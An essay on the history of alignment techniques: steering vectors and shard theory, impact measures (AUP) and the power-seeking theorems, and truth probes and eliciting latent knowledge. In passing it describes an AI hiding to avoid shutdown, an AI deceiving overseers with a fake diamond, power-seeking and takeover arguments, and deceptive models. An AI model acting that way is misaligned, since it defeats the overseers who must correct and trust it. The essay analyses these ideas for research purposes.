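# Whether AI safety techniques still carry the theories that motivated them

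## The three theories, the three techniques and four ways one can carry the other

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend, including systems that may one day become more capable than the people who oversee them. Much of the early work consisted of arguments about systems that did not yet exist. These arguments concerned what goals a trained system would have, what damage it might do during a harmless task, and whether anyone could find out what it had learned. A few of them led to working tools.

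The alignment researcher Alex Turner helped develop shard theory, an account of how people and trained agents come to have values, and then popularised steering vectors, which change a language model's behaviour while it runs. Turner had earlier worked on impact measures, penalties meant to keep an AI from causing large side effects. That work came before the power-seeking theorems, which prove that under certain conditions most goals make it optimal to keep one's options open. Contrast-consistent search, a 2022 method that trains a truth detector without labelled examples, came out of interest in eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows.

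Whether a technique works doesn't always show whether the theory that inspired it is true. Steering might work even if shard theory is false, and a truth detector might fail for reasons unrelated to whether an AI has knowledge worth eliciting. To separate these cases, we need terms for the techniques and for the ways a technique can be tied to a theory.

### Activations, probes and steering vectors

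A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. A language model's input is text cut into short pieces, and each layer of the network produces a list of numbers for each piece, often thousands of entries long. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Nobody assigns meanings to them. Training adjusts the weights, the stored numbers used in the arithmetic, and anything the activations encode is a by-product of that adjustment.

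A list of numbers can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode many concepts as directions in that space, so one direction might correspond to cheerful text and another to French text. Linear probes measure how far a point lies along such a direction, and steering vectors move the point along it.

To build a linear probe, a researcher runs the network on labeled examples, such as true and false statements about cities, and records the activations at some layer. The researcher then fits one coefficient per activation so that the weighted sum is high for the true statements and low for the false ones, without changing the network. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones is called a truth probe, whether the aim is to tell if a statement is true or if the model treats it as true. These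 two questions have different answers when the model is mistaken. A successful probe shows only that the information can be read from the activations, not that the network uses it.

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to a network's activations as it runs, without changing its weights. If the activations are *h* and the vector is *v*, the later layers receive *h* + *c*·*v*, where *c* sets the strength. The simplest method needs only two prompts. For example, a researcher can run the model on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. Adding the difference while the model writes about something else tends to make its text more positive.

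Researchers can also find a steering vector by training one directly. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examines why a model finetuned (trained further) on a small dataset can apply what it learned in situations unlike anything in that dataset. Finetuning often amounted to adding a single steering vector to the original model, and vectors trained from scratch produced the same effect.

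### Reward, policy and optimal policy

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a numerical score called the reward. A policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The optimal policy for a given reward collects the most reward over time, where later reward usually counts for less.

Suppose a robot must get from A to B, and a vase is on the shortest path. The robot earns a reward of 1 on arrival, and each step of delay cuts the value of that reward by a tenth. The direct route takes three steps and is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. The detour takes five steps and is worth about 0.59. The optimal policy goes through the vase because the reward function has no term for vases.

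An optimal policy follows mathematically from the environment and the reward, while a trained policy is whatever the learning process has produced when training stops. A trained policy may fall well short of the optimum, or score highly for reasons its designers never considered. Shard theory is largely a set of claims about how trained policies differ from optimal ones.

### Shard theory

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, illustrates the theory with friendship. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuitry activates. Credit assignment, the process that traces a reward back to its causes, then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. After enough repetitions, being around friends activates a learned influence on the person's decisions.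 Turner and Quintin Pope, who developed the theory together, call such an influence a shard. People have many shards, and what a person does depends on which ones the situation activates.

Turner later reduced the theory to three postulates about neural networks. The first is that trained networks compute with intermediate abstractions, such as whether a sentence is about cars. The second is that influences on a network's decisions specialise according to those abstractions, so a network might learn to make its text more positive or more negative whenever the car feature is active. The third is that the network's overall behaviour comes from all these influences together.

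The rival picture is an agent that pursues one fixed goal everywhere. The two pictures can lead to different predictions, for example about an agent trained on mazes where the exit is red and always somewhere in the right half. A single-goal agent would search for the exit in any maze. Turner expected the agent to have one component for going right and another for going to red things, each competent by itself, so it would head towards red squares when it could see them and right when nothing red was in view.

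By December 2022 the programme had grown to something like nine theses, some of them much bolder than the three postulates:

- Shards mostly attach to concepts in the agent's model of the world (juice, say) and seldom to raw sensations or to reward.
- Active shards push for plans, or "bid" for them, in ways that past reinforcement has shaped.
- Shards that pursue goals strategically gain control of the agent over time.
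- An agent's final values depend heavily on the path its training took and rather little on the network's architecture.
- Developers can choose a schedule of rewards that reliably produces the values they want.
- The same account fits human beings.

These can fail separately. A network could contain many context-dependent influences even if its developers did not know how to grow the ones they wanted. The programme also lacked a definition of a shard precise enough for two researchers to identify the same shards in the same network. In June 2026, *Team Shard*, the page of a research group that Turner mentors within the MATS training programme, still listed a formal version of the theory as future work.

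The essay sequence *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) added a companion claim under the title "Reward is not the optimization target". The first part is that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not, in general, come to value reward above everything else. The second is that designers should not read a reward function as a statement of how good each outcome is, because a reward changes the network by strengthening the computations that led to it.

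In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that were active at the time, mostly those for spotting and grabbing rubbish. On this argument, even if the robot later works out what the button does, it has no motive to seize it, because training never strengthened a computation aimed at the button.

One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner replied that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced humans, who mostly want other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it, such as reaching the exit or reaching red objects. Critics answered that fewer such stand-ins remain as training covers more tasks, until reward itself is the main thing left that fits every case. A 2023 note limits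 Turner's argument to one family of learning algorithms (model-free policy gradients). In 2025, Turner also conceded that a language model that has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins could think about it early enough for training to strengthen those thoughts.

### Impact measures

An impact measure is meant to penalise large side effects in general, so that the designer of the vase-breaking robot does not have to add separate penalties for broken vases, scratched floors and trampled cats. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the agent its task reward minus β·*d*, where *d* measures how far the world has moved from some baseline and β is the weight on that distance. If the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.3, the robot loses more than the 0.14 it gains by the short cut, so it walks round. The same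 penalty would not stop it from breaking eggs to make an omelette with a reward of 0.73, because it cannot make the omelette without breaking them.

Choosing the baseline is difficult because some baselines give the agent bad incentives. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it has a reason to prevent any irreversible change, including changes it should leave alone. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a sushi restaurant, where the agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. If the agent instead compares the world with one in which it had never acted, it may rescue a vase from the belt, collect the reward, and then put the vase back to break, because it would have broken without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that same step removes both incentives.

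The choice of the measure *d* can also cause problems. If *d* measures only whether the agent can still return to the baseline, breaking one vase incurs the same penalty as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use relative reachability, which measures how much harder each possible state has become to reach and takes the average.

Turner thought it was a mistake to start by measuring physical change. On Turner's account, an event has impact on someone when it changes that person's ability to get what they want. This requires some physical change, but even a large physical change can leave that ability unaffected. A bomb that goes off in an empty desert moves a great deal of matter and affects nobody, and jumbling stars that no one will ever reach would change the state of the universe enormously without mattering to anyone.

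Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, built a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP) on this idea. Besides its main reward, the agent has a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. It receives a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could pursue those auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. A factory robot that wrecks expensive equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the goal its designers should have given it. The penalty also covers gains in ability, because a robot that hides to avoid shutdown becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding.

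There is a step between the concept and the method which is easy to miss. The concept is about what people can achieve, while the penalty tracks what the AI can achieve. The bridge is a claim that abilities rise and fall together across very different goals. Turner and colleagues found some support for it in small grid worlds, where five random auxiliary goals were enough to make an agent avoid side effects. Had the abilities been unrelated, they would have expected to need an enormous number. Turner kept the concept and the method apart when assigning probabilities, giving 95% to the claim that the concept describes how people feel impact and 65% to the claim that some version of AUP solves side effects for a very wide range of real tasks and less-than-human agents. (POWER, the quantity in the power-seeking theorems, is also a measure of ability across goals.)

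### Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) concerns harm that overseers cannot see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI operates the vault's machinery. Its core is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out plans whose footage looks good. Many of these plans are too complicated for a person to follow, so the raters can judge them only by the footage. They would therefore rate a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake as highly as one that stops a thief.

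But the predictor probably couldn't forecast the footage correctly without representing the swap somewhere in its computation. ELK is the problem of training the system to report facts like this one. The natural first attempt is to add a second output, the reporter, which takes the predictor's internal computation as input, much as a probe takes activations. Developers train the reporter to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" in cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones.

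Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is still in the vault. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer, so it reports that the diamond is safe when a fake would fool a person. If people label the training cases correctly, both reporters give the same answers on those cases and get the same score. If people make even a few mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them.

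Christiano and colleagues require any proposed solution to work in the worst case. They describe their research as a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker looks for a coherent scenario, however improbable, where it produces a bad reporter. In one round, the builder has the vault's human operator try to trick other observers and then label what really happened, which catches a reporter that merely imitates the observers. The breaker responds with a reporter that reasons as well as possible using human concepts. It sees through every trick a human operator could devise and fails only when the AI exploits physics that people do not understand.

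The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, has two reasons for being so strict. A method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards and leave little time to find another, and simple imagined cases are quicker to study than messy real ones. ARC also wants a solution that needs only slightly more computation than training the AI without it. It is lenient about the questions, however. A counterexample counts only if the model understands the question, knows the right answer and gives an unambiguously wrong one, so borderline cases do not rule out a proposal. ARC presented ELK as an open problem that it considered central to alignment.

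### Four links between an idea and a technique

The three ideas differ in kind. Shard theory makes empirical claims about how agents work, which experiments can support or refute. AUP is a proposed method based on a concept of impact. The method can perform well or badly, and the concept can be apt or clumsy. ELK is a problem, which people can solve, give up on or show to rest on a confusion, but can't refute. Asking whether a technique supports its theory is therefore too blunt for all three, and it helps to separate four ways a technique can be linked to its theory.

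Many cooks sear steak because someone told them that the crust seals in the juices. Their searing has an *origin link* to the sealing theory because the theory led them to the technique. A *content link* exists when the technique's definition uses the theory's concepts. "Brown both sides in a very hot pan" has no content link to the sealing theory, but "Sear until the surface has sealed" does, because a cook needs the concept of a seal to know when to stop.

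A *dependence link* exists when the technique works only if the theory's claims are true. Searing for flavour doesn't depend on the sealing theory, since browned meat tastes good whether or not the juice stays in. But a caterer who sells cooked steak by weight, and sears it to keep it heavy, needs the crust to hold water. An *evidence link* exists when the technique's results are more likely if the theory is true than if its rivals are. A delicious steak is just as likely if browning alone accounts for the flavour, so it isn't evidence that searing seals in juice. Weighing seared and unseared steaks after cooking would be a proper test. The sealing theory fails that test, but cooks still sear their steaks.

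The origin link can hold without the others, and each of them can hold without it. The caterer could have discovered searing by accident and would still depend on the seal. Someone who has never heard of the theory can weigh two steaks and produce evidence about it. Dependence and evidence are more closely related. If a technique works only when a theory is true, seeing it work is strong evidence for the theory, but a result can also favour a theory even though the technique would have worked without it. A technique that depends on a theory supplies no evidence until someone tries it.

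For an idea that is not itself a theory, we look for the claims it depends on. AUP assumes that impact is a change in what agents can achieve and that abilities correlate across goals. A later result could use either claim without the penalty. ELK assumes that a model can contain information it does not report and that some of this information translates into human terms. A truth probe might need both assumptions to hold but not need a reporter that works in every scenario a breaker can invent.

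## What inventors and later users say about the theories

Whether a theory led to a technique is a historical question, and the inventors are usually the best witnesses. If a cook says the first steak was seared to seal in the juices, we can believe that account and still reject the theory that searing does this. But memories shift once a technique becomes famous, and an inventor who also teaches the theory would like it to get the credit. Notes from before the invention are therefore better evidence than a memoir. It also helps to know whether other people were using the technique without the theory, since that would make the theory only one of several routes to it.

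### Steering vectors and shard theory

Turner and Pope worked on shard theory from February to December 2022. Turner then switched to experiments and later gave three reasons: AI was moving quickly, arguing on the forum LessWrong had become tiring, and the researcher Andrew Critch had argued that such debates achieve little. Critch's advice, as Turner remembered it, was to do something other people did not know how to do, show them the result, and credit shard theory when someone asked how it was done. Turner's account then moves directly to the discovery of steering vectors.

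The first vector came from a small network that other researchers had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In January 2023 Turner compared the network's activations on the same maze with and without the cheese. Subtracting the difference, which Turner called the cheese vector, made the mouse largely ignore the cheese. One reader of an early post about the project saw no connection to shard theory except the team's name, Team Shard. Turner replied that without the theory there would have been no project and no such interventions. The team had gone looking for shards and, in Turner's opinion, had found them. But Turner admitted not having carefully worked out how much credit the theory deserved, and expected that to depend on the predictions and reasoning recorded in advance.

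This is good evidence about origins, because Turner was answering a puzzled reader and volunteered the weak point. Whether the team really found shards is a separate question, and Turner's opinion on it is only as reliable as the experiment.

Shard theory gives a reason to look for goals in a network's activations, which Julian Schulz explained in a short argument that the team published in May 2023. A network's weights store how it behaves in general, while its activations hold information about the present situation. If an agent had one permanent goal, we would expect to find it in the weights. Editing the activations might then mislead the agent about where it is, but would not change what it pursues. If the agent instead has many goals, and the situation determines which of them is active, the activations should also hold that information, and editing them might switch one goal off and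 another on. However, the argument appeared four months after the cheese vector, so it may be a later explanation of the technique rather than the motivation for it.

In January 2023, when the cheese vector had worked on only a few mazes, Turner also estimated a 60% chance that similar edits could quickly remove or modify a language model's values without retraining. Turner lowered the estimate to 35% on 4 March, after some other vectors had failed in the maze network, and raised it to 65% on 9 March, after seeing further results and learning of related work.

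The date shows that Turner was confident before the technique succeeded, but it is weaker evidence of why he was confident. The reason the team gave at the time was how easily they had got their result. The first and simplest method they tried had mostly worked on the first network they looked at, so they thought something equally simple might remove deception from a more sophisticated model. Someone with no opinion about shard theory could have drawn the same lesson.

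In 2024 the AI company Anthropic put *Golden Gate Claude*, a modified version of its model Claude, online for 24 hours. The demonstration came from research that had found a combination of neurons in the model that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It spread widely, and Turner returned to the old forecast to claim credit for recognizing early that such edits were important. Turner added that the field had given too little credit to the team's two papers, on the maze network and on the language model GPT-2, and asked people to cite them.

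By then, Turner was describing the forecast as a 60% chance that the technique would be "a big deal" for language models. The original note was more careful and left open whether such edits would work well, deeply or reliably. Turner also wrote that the forecast came well before anyone had run steering vectors on language models, but someone had already done so by that point.

Subramani, Suresh and Peters had introduced both the name and a method in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), eight months before the cheese vector. They wanted better control over the text that language models write, and asked whether a model already contained the information needed to produce a given sentence. They froze the weights of a small version of GPT-2, then adjusted a random vector step by step until adding it to the activations made the chosen sentence as likely as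 possible. The model reproduced its target sentences almost perfectly when they added such vectors in the middle layers, but mostly failed to when they added them at the first layer or just before the output.

Subramani and colleagues also averaged the vectors for 100 positive sentences from restaurant and business reviews, did the same for 100 negative ones, and took the difference. Adding twice that difference to the vector for "the taste is excellent!" gave "the taste is unpleasant." They presented the work as an alternative to finetuning and careful prompt design. Turner and Pope were still developing shard theory when the paper appeared.

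Subramani and colleagues had to search for each vector by optimisation, whereas Turner's team needed only two prompts and a subtraction. The team claimed to be the first to steer a language model without such a search, but not the first overall. Turner may have had this narrower claim in mind in 2024. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) cites Subramani and colleagues for the term "steering vector" in its abstract.

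Subtracting vectors was already an old technique by then. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues trained a network to represent words as vectors, and found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen". In 2016 Tom White made a "smile vector" for a program that generates faces by subtracting the average vector for unsmiling faces from the average for smiling ones, then added it to new faces to make them smile. He found that the vector also made faces look less masculine unless the examples contained men and women in balanced numbers, because women in the photographs smiled more often. Turner's team described both results in its review of earlier work.

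Shard theory led Turner to steering vectors, but others had already reached nearly the same technique without it. Turner's note of 9 March 2023 suggests that the team found the technique independently and learned about its predecessors afterwards. The theory gave the team a reason to try the edit on an agent and a way to interpret the result as a change of goals.

By October 2024 Turner was also describing shard theory more modestly. Turner still thought it broadly correct but wished it had been called a "shard frame", because "theory" had confused people. Turner also wished its claims had been stated as clear propositions that critics could attack. In 2022 Turner had given this line of thinking about a 5% chance of being a direct and reasonably short path to solving alignment. A frame can be useful if it suggests where to look, so the new name fits the part shard theory played in early 2023,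 but it is much harder to say what would count against a frame than against a theory.

Turner added that shard theory fits chatbots less naturally than it fits agents. To Turner, it seemed easier to guess at the shards in a maze-solving network or a person than at those behind the "motivations" of Google's Gemini Pro. This makes it harder to count the popularity of steering as a success for shard theory, because steering became popular in language models. Turner still found the theory a productive way to think about language models.

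### From impact measures to the power-seeking theorems

Turner has given two accounts of why the work on power began. The first comes from a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research. The host, Daniel Filan, asked why an AUP agent, which preserves its ability to pursue random goals, should also preserve anything that people care about.

When writing the AUP paper in 2019, Turner had intuitive answers, but no formal one, to why an agent's abilities to pursue different goals rise and fall together. An agent that dies can't pursue any goal, and one that gains speed can probably pursue most goals better. According to the interview, Turner wrote the next paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), to find out what in the structure of the world causes this pattern. Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli were coauthors.

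The second account leaves AUP out. In 2024, Turner recalled having a strong sense in 2019 that instrumental convergence should be mathematically provable. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to want some of the same things along the way, such as survival and resources. The post that announced the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, also starts from this idea, and its first sentence is about a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are the standard mathematical model of an environment in reinforcement learning.)

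Both accounts can be true. A puzzle about one's own method and a famous unproved conjecture are both good reasons to start proving things, and they may have led to the same theorems. The earlier account has the advantage that it was written closer to the events and contains an admission of ignorance that did not help the AUP paper. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* also cites the AUP paper, but this adds little evidence because researchers routinely cite their own previous work.

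Turner's essay sequence "Reframing Impact", written in about 700 hours over nine months, shows how closely connected the two projects had become. It begins with the question of what impact is and covers the theorems partway through. It then introduces the "catastrophic convergence conjecture", which holds that goals that don't match human values tend to make catastrophic behaviour optimal because they give the agent a reason to seek power. After that, it returns to AUP with a new purpose. If catastrophes come from agents gaining power, a penalty on gaining power might prevent them.

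According to the first account, the theorems were originally meant to explain why AUP works in small environments. "Reframing Impact" later used them as part of its argument for applying something like AUP to very capable agents. Turner assigned a 70% probability to the conjecture and 85% to the claim that, if it was true, an ideal form of AUP would prevent catastrophe.

The same work later helped turn Turner away from the approach. In the 2021 interview, Turner said that very few objectives would lead a strong maximiser to choose a non-catastrophic outcome, and cited the power-seeking paper in support. Giving a powerful AI an objective to maximise therefore seemed unpromising, even with a penalty attached. Turner also had a worry unrelated to the theorems: if developers had a knob that set how much impact an AI could have, competing companies would each be tempted to turn it up a little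 further, and one of them would eventually turn it too far.

The idea that the theorems formalise is older than AUP. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad cites Omohundro's paper and a 2012 paper by Nick Bostrom for the claim that a wide variety of agents would find power useful. In the first formal treatment on Thorstad's list, from 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares concluded that most goals would give an agent reason to exert a great deal of control over the future if those goals depend on resources. Turner objected that this does not explain what a resource is or why an agent's goals should depend on it, and tried to avoid the assumption.

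So Turner did not get the thesis about power from impact measures, though they may have provided a reason to take it up in 2019 and a habit of asking how well an agent could pursue a range of goals. Other research had already taken a similar approach. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* cites earlier work by Christoph Salge and colleagues on "empowerment", a measure of how much an agent can influence its surroundings.

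In 2022, at the end of a doctorate on impact measures and power-seeking, Turner regretted not leaving both topics much sooner. The problems were comfortable and clearly defined, and proving new theorems felt good whether or not they helped. Turner now called AUP pointless for aligning artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), though still delightful as science.

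Another researcher who had moved on from impact measures agreed about those but defended the theorems. They had often sent the power-seeking paper to colleagues at DeepMind, because a formal conference paper was a better reference for that audience than Omohundro's. Turner replied that it was hard to imagine someone looking back and saying the alignment problem might have gone unsolved without this work on power, though the other researcher found that plausible. Turner also admitted that such thought experiments can make any line of research look small.

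In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". By October 2024, Turner had mixed feelings about the papers and occasionally thought about retracting the main one. The original worry behind impact measures now seemed quaint to Turner, who thought a robot that ran on a language model might break a vase through clumsiness but was unlikely to take a request to clean the room so literally that it smashed the vase to save time. Turner still thought that AUP might one day help AI agents check with people before drastic actions, unless simply telling them to check turned out to be enough.

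Authors seldom criticize their own work, which is a reason to trust these regrets, but by 2022 Turner had a new theory, shard theory, to promote. In his note of May 2023, he criticizes the post's account of what reward functions do and refers readers to "Reward is not the optimization target", one of shard theory's central essays. A reader who doubts that essay has less reason to accept his verdict on the theorems.

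Turner noticed a similar problem in 2022. After shard theory made Turner more hopeful about alignment, Turner also became more pessimistic about AUP, ELK and other approaches, even though the theory contained no specific objection to them. Turner suspected that the old hopes had been a way to avoid thinking that alignment was doomed. Turner's candour makes this account of the change of mind more credible, but the account also shows that the change is poor evidence against AUP or ELK.

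### Truth probes and the problem of latent knowledge

There is less on record about truth probes, and it is less personal. Collin Burns, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, developed contrast-consistent search with Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt, and explained the reasoning behind it in an essay for alignment researchers. Burns wanted models to be honest even when they knew much more than people. The usual method, training a model on human ratings of its answers, fails at that point because the raters can no longer tell which answers are right.

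Burns wrote that this problem was similar to ELK in many ways. But ARC required a solution that works in any coherent scenario a breaker can invent, while Burns was content with experiments on the networks people train. Burns suspected that regularities in those networks would be very helpful for solving the problem, and perhaps necessary. In an interview about the same work, Burns complained that much alignment theory was ungrounded and in some ways too focused on the worst case, even though real deep learning systems often generalise remarkably well.

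Burns certainly knew the ELK research. In the essay, Burns thanks Paul Christiano, who co-wrote ELK, for discussions, and points readers who want a concrete definition of honesty to ELK's. This contact and the similarity between the problems show a shared concern, but they don't show that ELK inspired the work, in the sense that Burns would have done something else without it.

Other people strengthened the association between CCS and ELK. A later reviewer on LessWrong classified CCS as an average-case variant of ELK. A commenter on the interview had tagged it "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" because no other tag seemed suitable, and asked whether the tag was right.

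The ideas behind the method also came from elsewhere. Burns listed three, of which two are general lessons about neural networks and one is elementary logic. The first is that networks learn to represent whatever helps them with their task. A language model that has just read a lot of true sentences should expect more of them, so keeping track of truth would help it. The second is that networks often represent such things simply, perhaps as a direction in activation space, as the arithmetic with "king" and "queen" had suggested. The third is that truth has a logical structure that few other features share, since a statement and its negation can't both be true.

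Linear probes were already familiar when the ELK report came out. Alain and Bengio had introduced them five years earlier, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), as a general tool for examining neural networks. The paper started from the puzzle that a simple classifier usually does better on later layers, even though a layer can't contain more information about the input than it receives from the layer before it.

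They illustrated the answer with the example of a person who must recognize a lion in time to run away. A picture file printed as raw code may contain more information than a small photograph of the lion, but the person could only read the photograph quickly enough. In the same way, a network gradually turns its input into a form easier to use. On ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, a probe's error rate fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last layer they listed.

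Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout the network to take measurements without affecting it. They also saw that researchers could use a probe to test for any property, not only the categories a network had learned to recognise. Researchers can therefore train a truth probe using only a set of statements labelled true or false.

Burns and colleagues added a way to do without that knowledge. This is the method's closest link to ELK. The ELK report raises the concern that a reporter might learn to repeat what people believe, because people supply the labels. Burns avoided labels for much the same reason. A method that never uses human judgements has no obvious reason to stop working once a model overtakes human judges, so success on easy questions might be evidence that it works on hard ones. But the same concern motivates much other work on supervising advanced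 AI, and Burns presented it as a problem with human feedback in general. Burns knew of ELK and shared its central concern but never said that ELK led to the method, so the written record supports a weaker claim about the method's origin than Turner's testimony does for steering.

### How later work introduces the tools

Critch's plan for shard theory was to show people a result, then tell them which theory it came from. The 2023 steering paper took the first step. Its abstract begins with the practical problem that prompts and finetuning fail to bring out everything a language model can do. It offers steering as a remedy and does not mention shard theory. A longer account of the same research, from three months earlier, had credited it to "the shard theory model internals team" and included Schulz's argument. The difference is probably partly because the longer account was for alignment researchers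 who had followed the debates about shard theory, while the paper was for anyone who works on language models.

Anthropic explained its Golden Gate demonstration in terms of "features", which are concepts that become active inside a model when it reads relevant text or sees relevant images. Its researchers had found millions of them. This explanation is closely related to the linear representation hypothesis. A shard is a goal or influence that reward has strengthened, and a feature for a bridge need not be one.

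More recent university research shows how people now justify steering. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) asked in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* why steering works well for some concepts and badly for others. They tested six models on 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. For each dataset, they made a steering vector from the average difference between activations for wanted and unwanted answers. They then measured how far apart the two groups of activations were, relative to the spread within each group. Steering tended to work better when the groups were better separated, with a correlation of 0.76 across the models.

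Bhattarai and Alhanai introduce steering through the linear representation hypothesis, and cite Subramani and colleagues alongside Turner's team. They prefer to explain failures by saying that other features contaminated the difference between the examples, so the examples did not reveal the right direction. The main text mentions neither shard theory nor ELK, although five of the datasets concern truthfulness. A shard theorist might have looked for other explanations, such as several influences competing for control of the answer, but Bhattarai and Alhanai did not need that idea to ask their question or propose an answer.

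The introduction to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is even more practical. Cao and colleagues describe steering as a light and flexible way to adapt a model, because it needs neither new weights nor a longer prompt. They mention applications from changing a model's tone to strengthening its refusal of unsafe requests. They then ask whether a vector from one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make a model behave harmfully in unrelated areas. They treat steering as an ordinary machine learning tool with ordinary risks, and their introduction does not appeal to shard theory or ELK.

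Turner's later projects follow the same pattern. At Google DeepMind in 2025, Turner and colleagues trained models to ignore irrelevant cues in a prompt, such as a remark that a mathematics expert favours the wrong answer. One version of the method pushes the activations for the prompt with the cue towards those for the same prompt without it. Turner's summary presents this as a way to avoid training on outdated examples. Turner has also mentored a research group called Team Shard, which in 2024 worked on finding steering vectors without labelled examples and on confining what a network learns to chosen parts of the network. The abstracts of those projects discuss hidden behaviours, transparency and control but don't mention shards, though the theory remains in the group's name and, by Turner's account, as a way of thinking.

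These omissions are limited evidence, because researchers cite what their readers need to follow and check the work, and few would recount how somebody else first came to try a method. A paper can also rely on an idea without naming it. But these papers refer to directions and features, not shards. They would have had to mention shards if a steering vector could only be defined in terms of them, or if its users had to assume them to explain a failure.

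ELK has stayed more visible in work on probes, at least at EleutherAI, a research group that followed up CCS. The group called its project "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", and its page opens with the problem that Christiano and colleagues posed. EleutherAI warns that the usual way to find out what a model knows, asking it, could be dangerous if the model has learned to deceive. It adds that ordinary language models are not simply trained to tell the truth either, because people often write false things. The page then presents CCS as the method the group is building on. It keeps ELK's question but leaves out the worst-case standard, as Burns's work did. Researchers can use the question to guide their work without settling whether it has a complete solution.

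People who cite the power-seeking papers tend to place them in another tradition, that of Omohundro and Bostrom, which a reader can follow without having heard of broken vases or AUP. Thorstad, for example, groups them with the paper by Benson-Tilsen and Soares as attempts to state formally why artificial agents are likely to seek power, and asks how much they add to the case for an existential threat from AI.

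*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also treats the theorems as possible support for the argument that AI systems will disempower humanity, and finds the support lacking. One could use the theorems to argue that agents tend to keep their options open. But an agent can do this without pursuing its goals in a way that is catastrophic for people, so the argument needs a further step. One could also argue that keeping options open amounts to gaining power. But in Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent has more power when it is in a better position to achieve its goals. An AI would unsurprisingly seek that kind of power, and it doesn't follow that people would lose power as a result.

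AUP needed a link between what an AI can achieve and what people can achieve. Anyone who uses the theorems to predict human disempowerment needs a similar link between an AI's gains and people's losses.

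## What the power-seeking proofs keep from impact measures

AUP and the power-seeking theorems both start from how well an agent could pursue goals that nobody has given it. AUP penalises changes in this ability, and the theorems define power as its average. We can compare the formulas, then check which claims about impact the proofs use, to see how much the two have in common.

### The two formulas

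Both formulas use the value of a state. For a reward function *R*, the value *V*(*s*, *R*) is the total discounted reward an agent would collect from state *s* onwards if it pursued *R* perfectly. *Q*(*s*, *a*, *R*) is the same total if the agent first takes action *a*. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, which was 0.9 in the vase example.

In AUP, the agent has auxiliary reward functions *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on. Turner and colleagues define the penalty for an action as

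Penalty(*s*, *a*) = sum over *i* of |*Q*(*s*, *a*, *R*ᵢ) − *Q*(*s*, nothing, *R*ᵢ)|

The agent then maximises its main reward minus λ × Penalty/Scale. One choice for the scale is the sum of the auxiliary values when the agent does nothing, so that doubling every auxiliary reward leaves the result unchanged. λ sets how cautious the agent is, and Turner and colleagues suggest loosely interpreting it as the designer's estimate of how wrong the main reward might be. With λ above 1, their agent never finishes a task if finishing ends the episode. Ending the episode reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equals the scale, and a reward of 1 for the task shrinks to 1 − λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the formula to other kinds of score and adjusts λ while the system runs.

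The definition of power in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* is

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over *R* of [*V*(*s*, *R*) − *R*(*s*)]

The average is over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for being in the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front converts the total into roughly a reward per step, so the value stays finite as γ approaches 1.

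Both formulas therefore measure what an agent could attain under many goals, but they combine the goals differently. AUP adds up the size of every change, so a gain for one goal can't cancel a loss for another, as it can in POWER.

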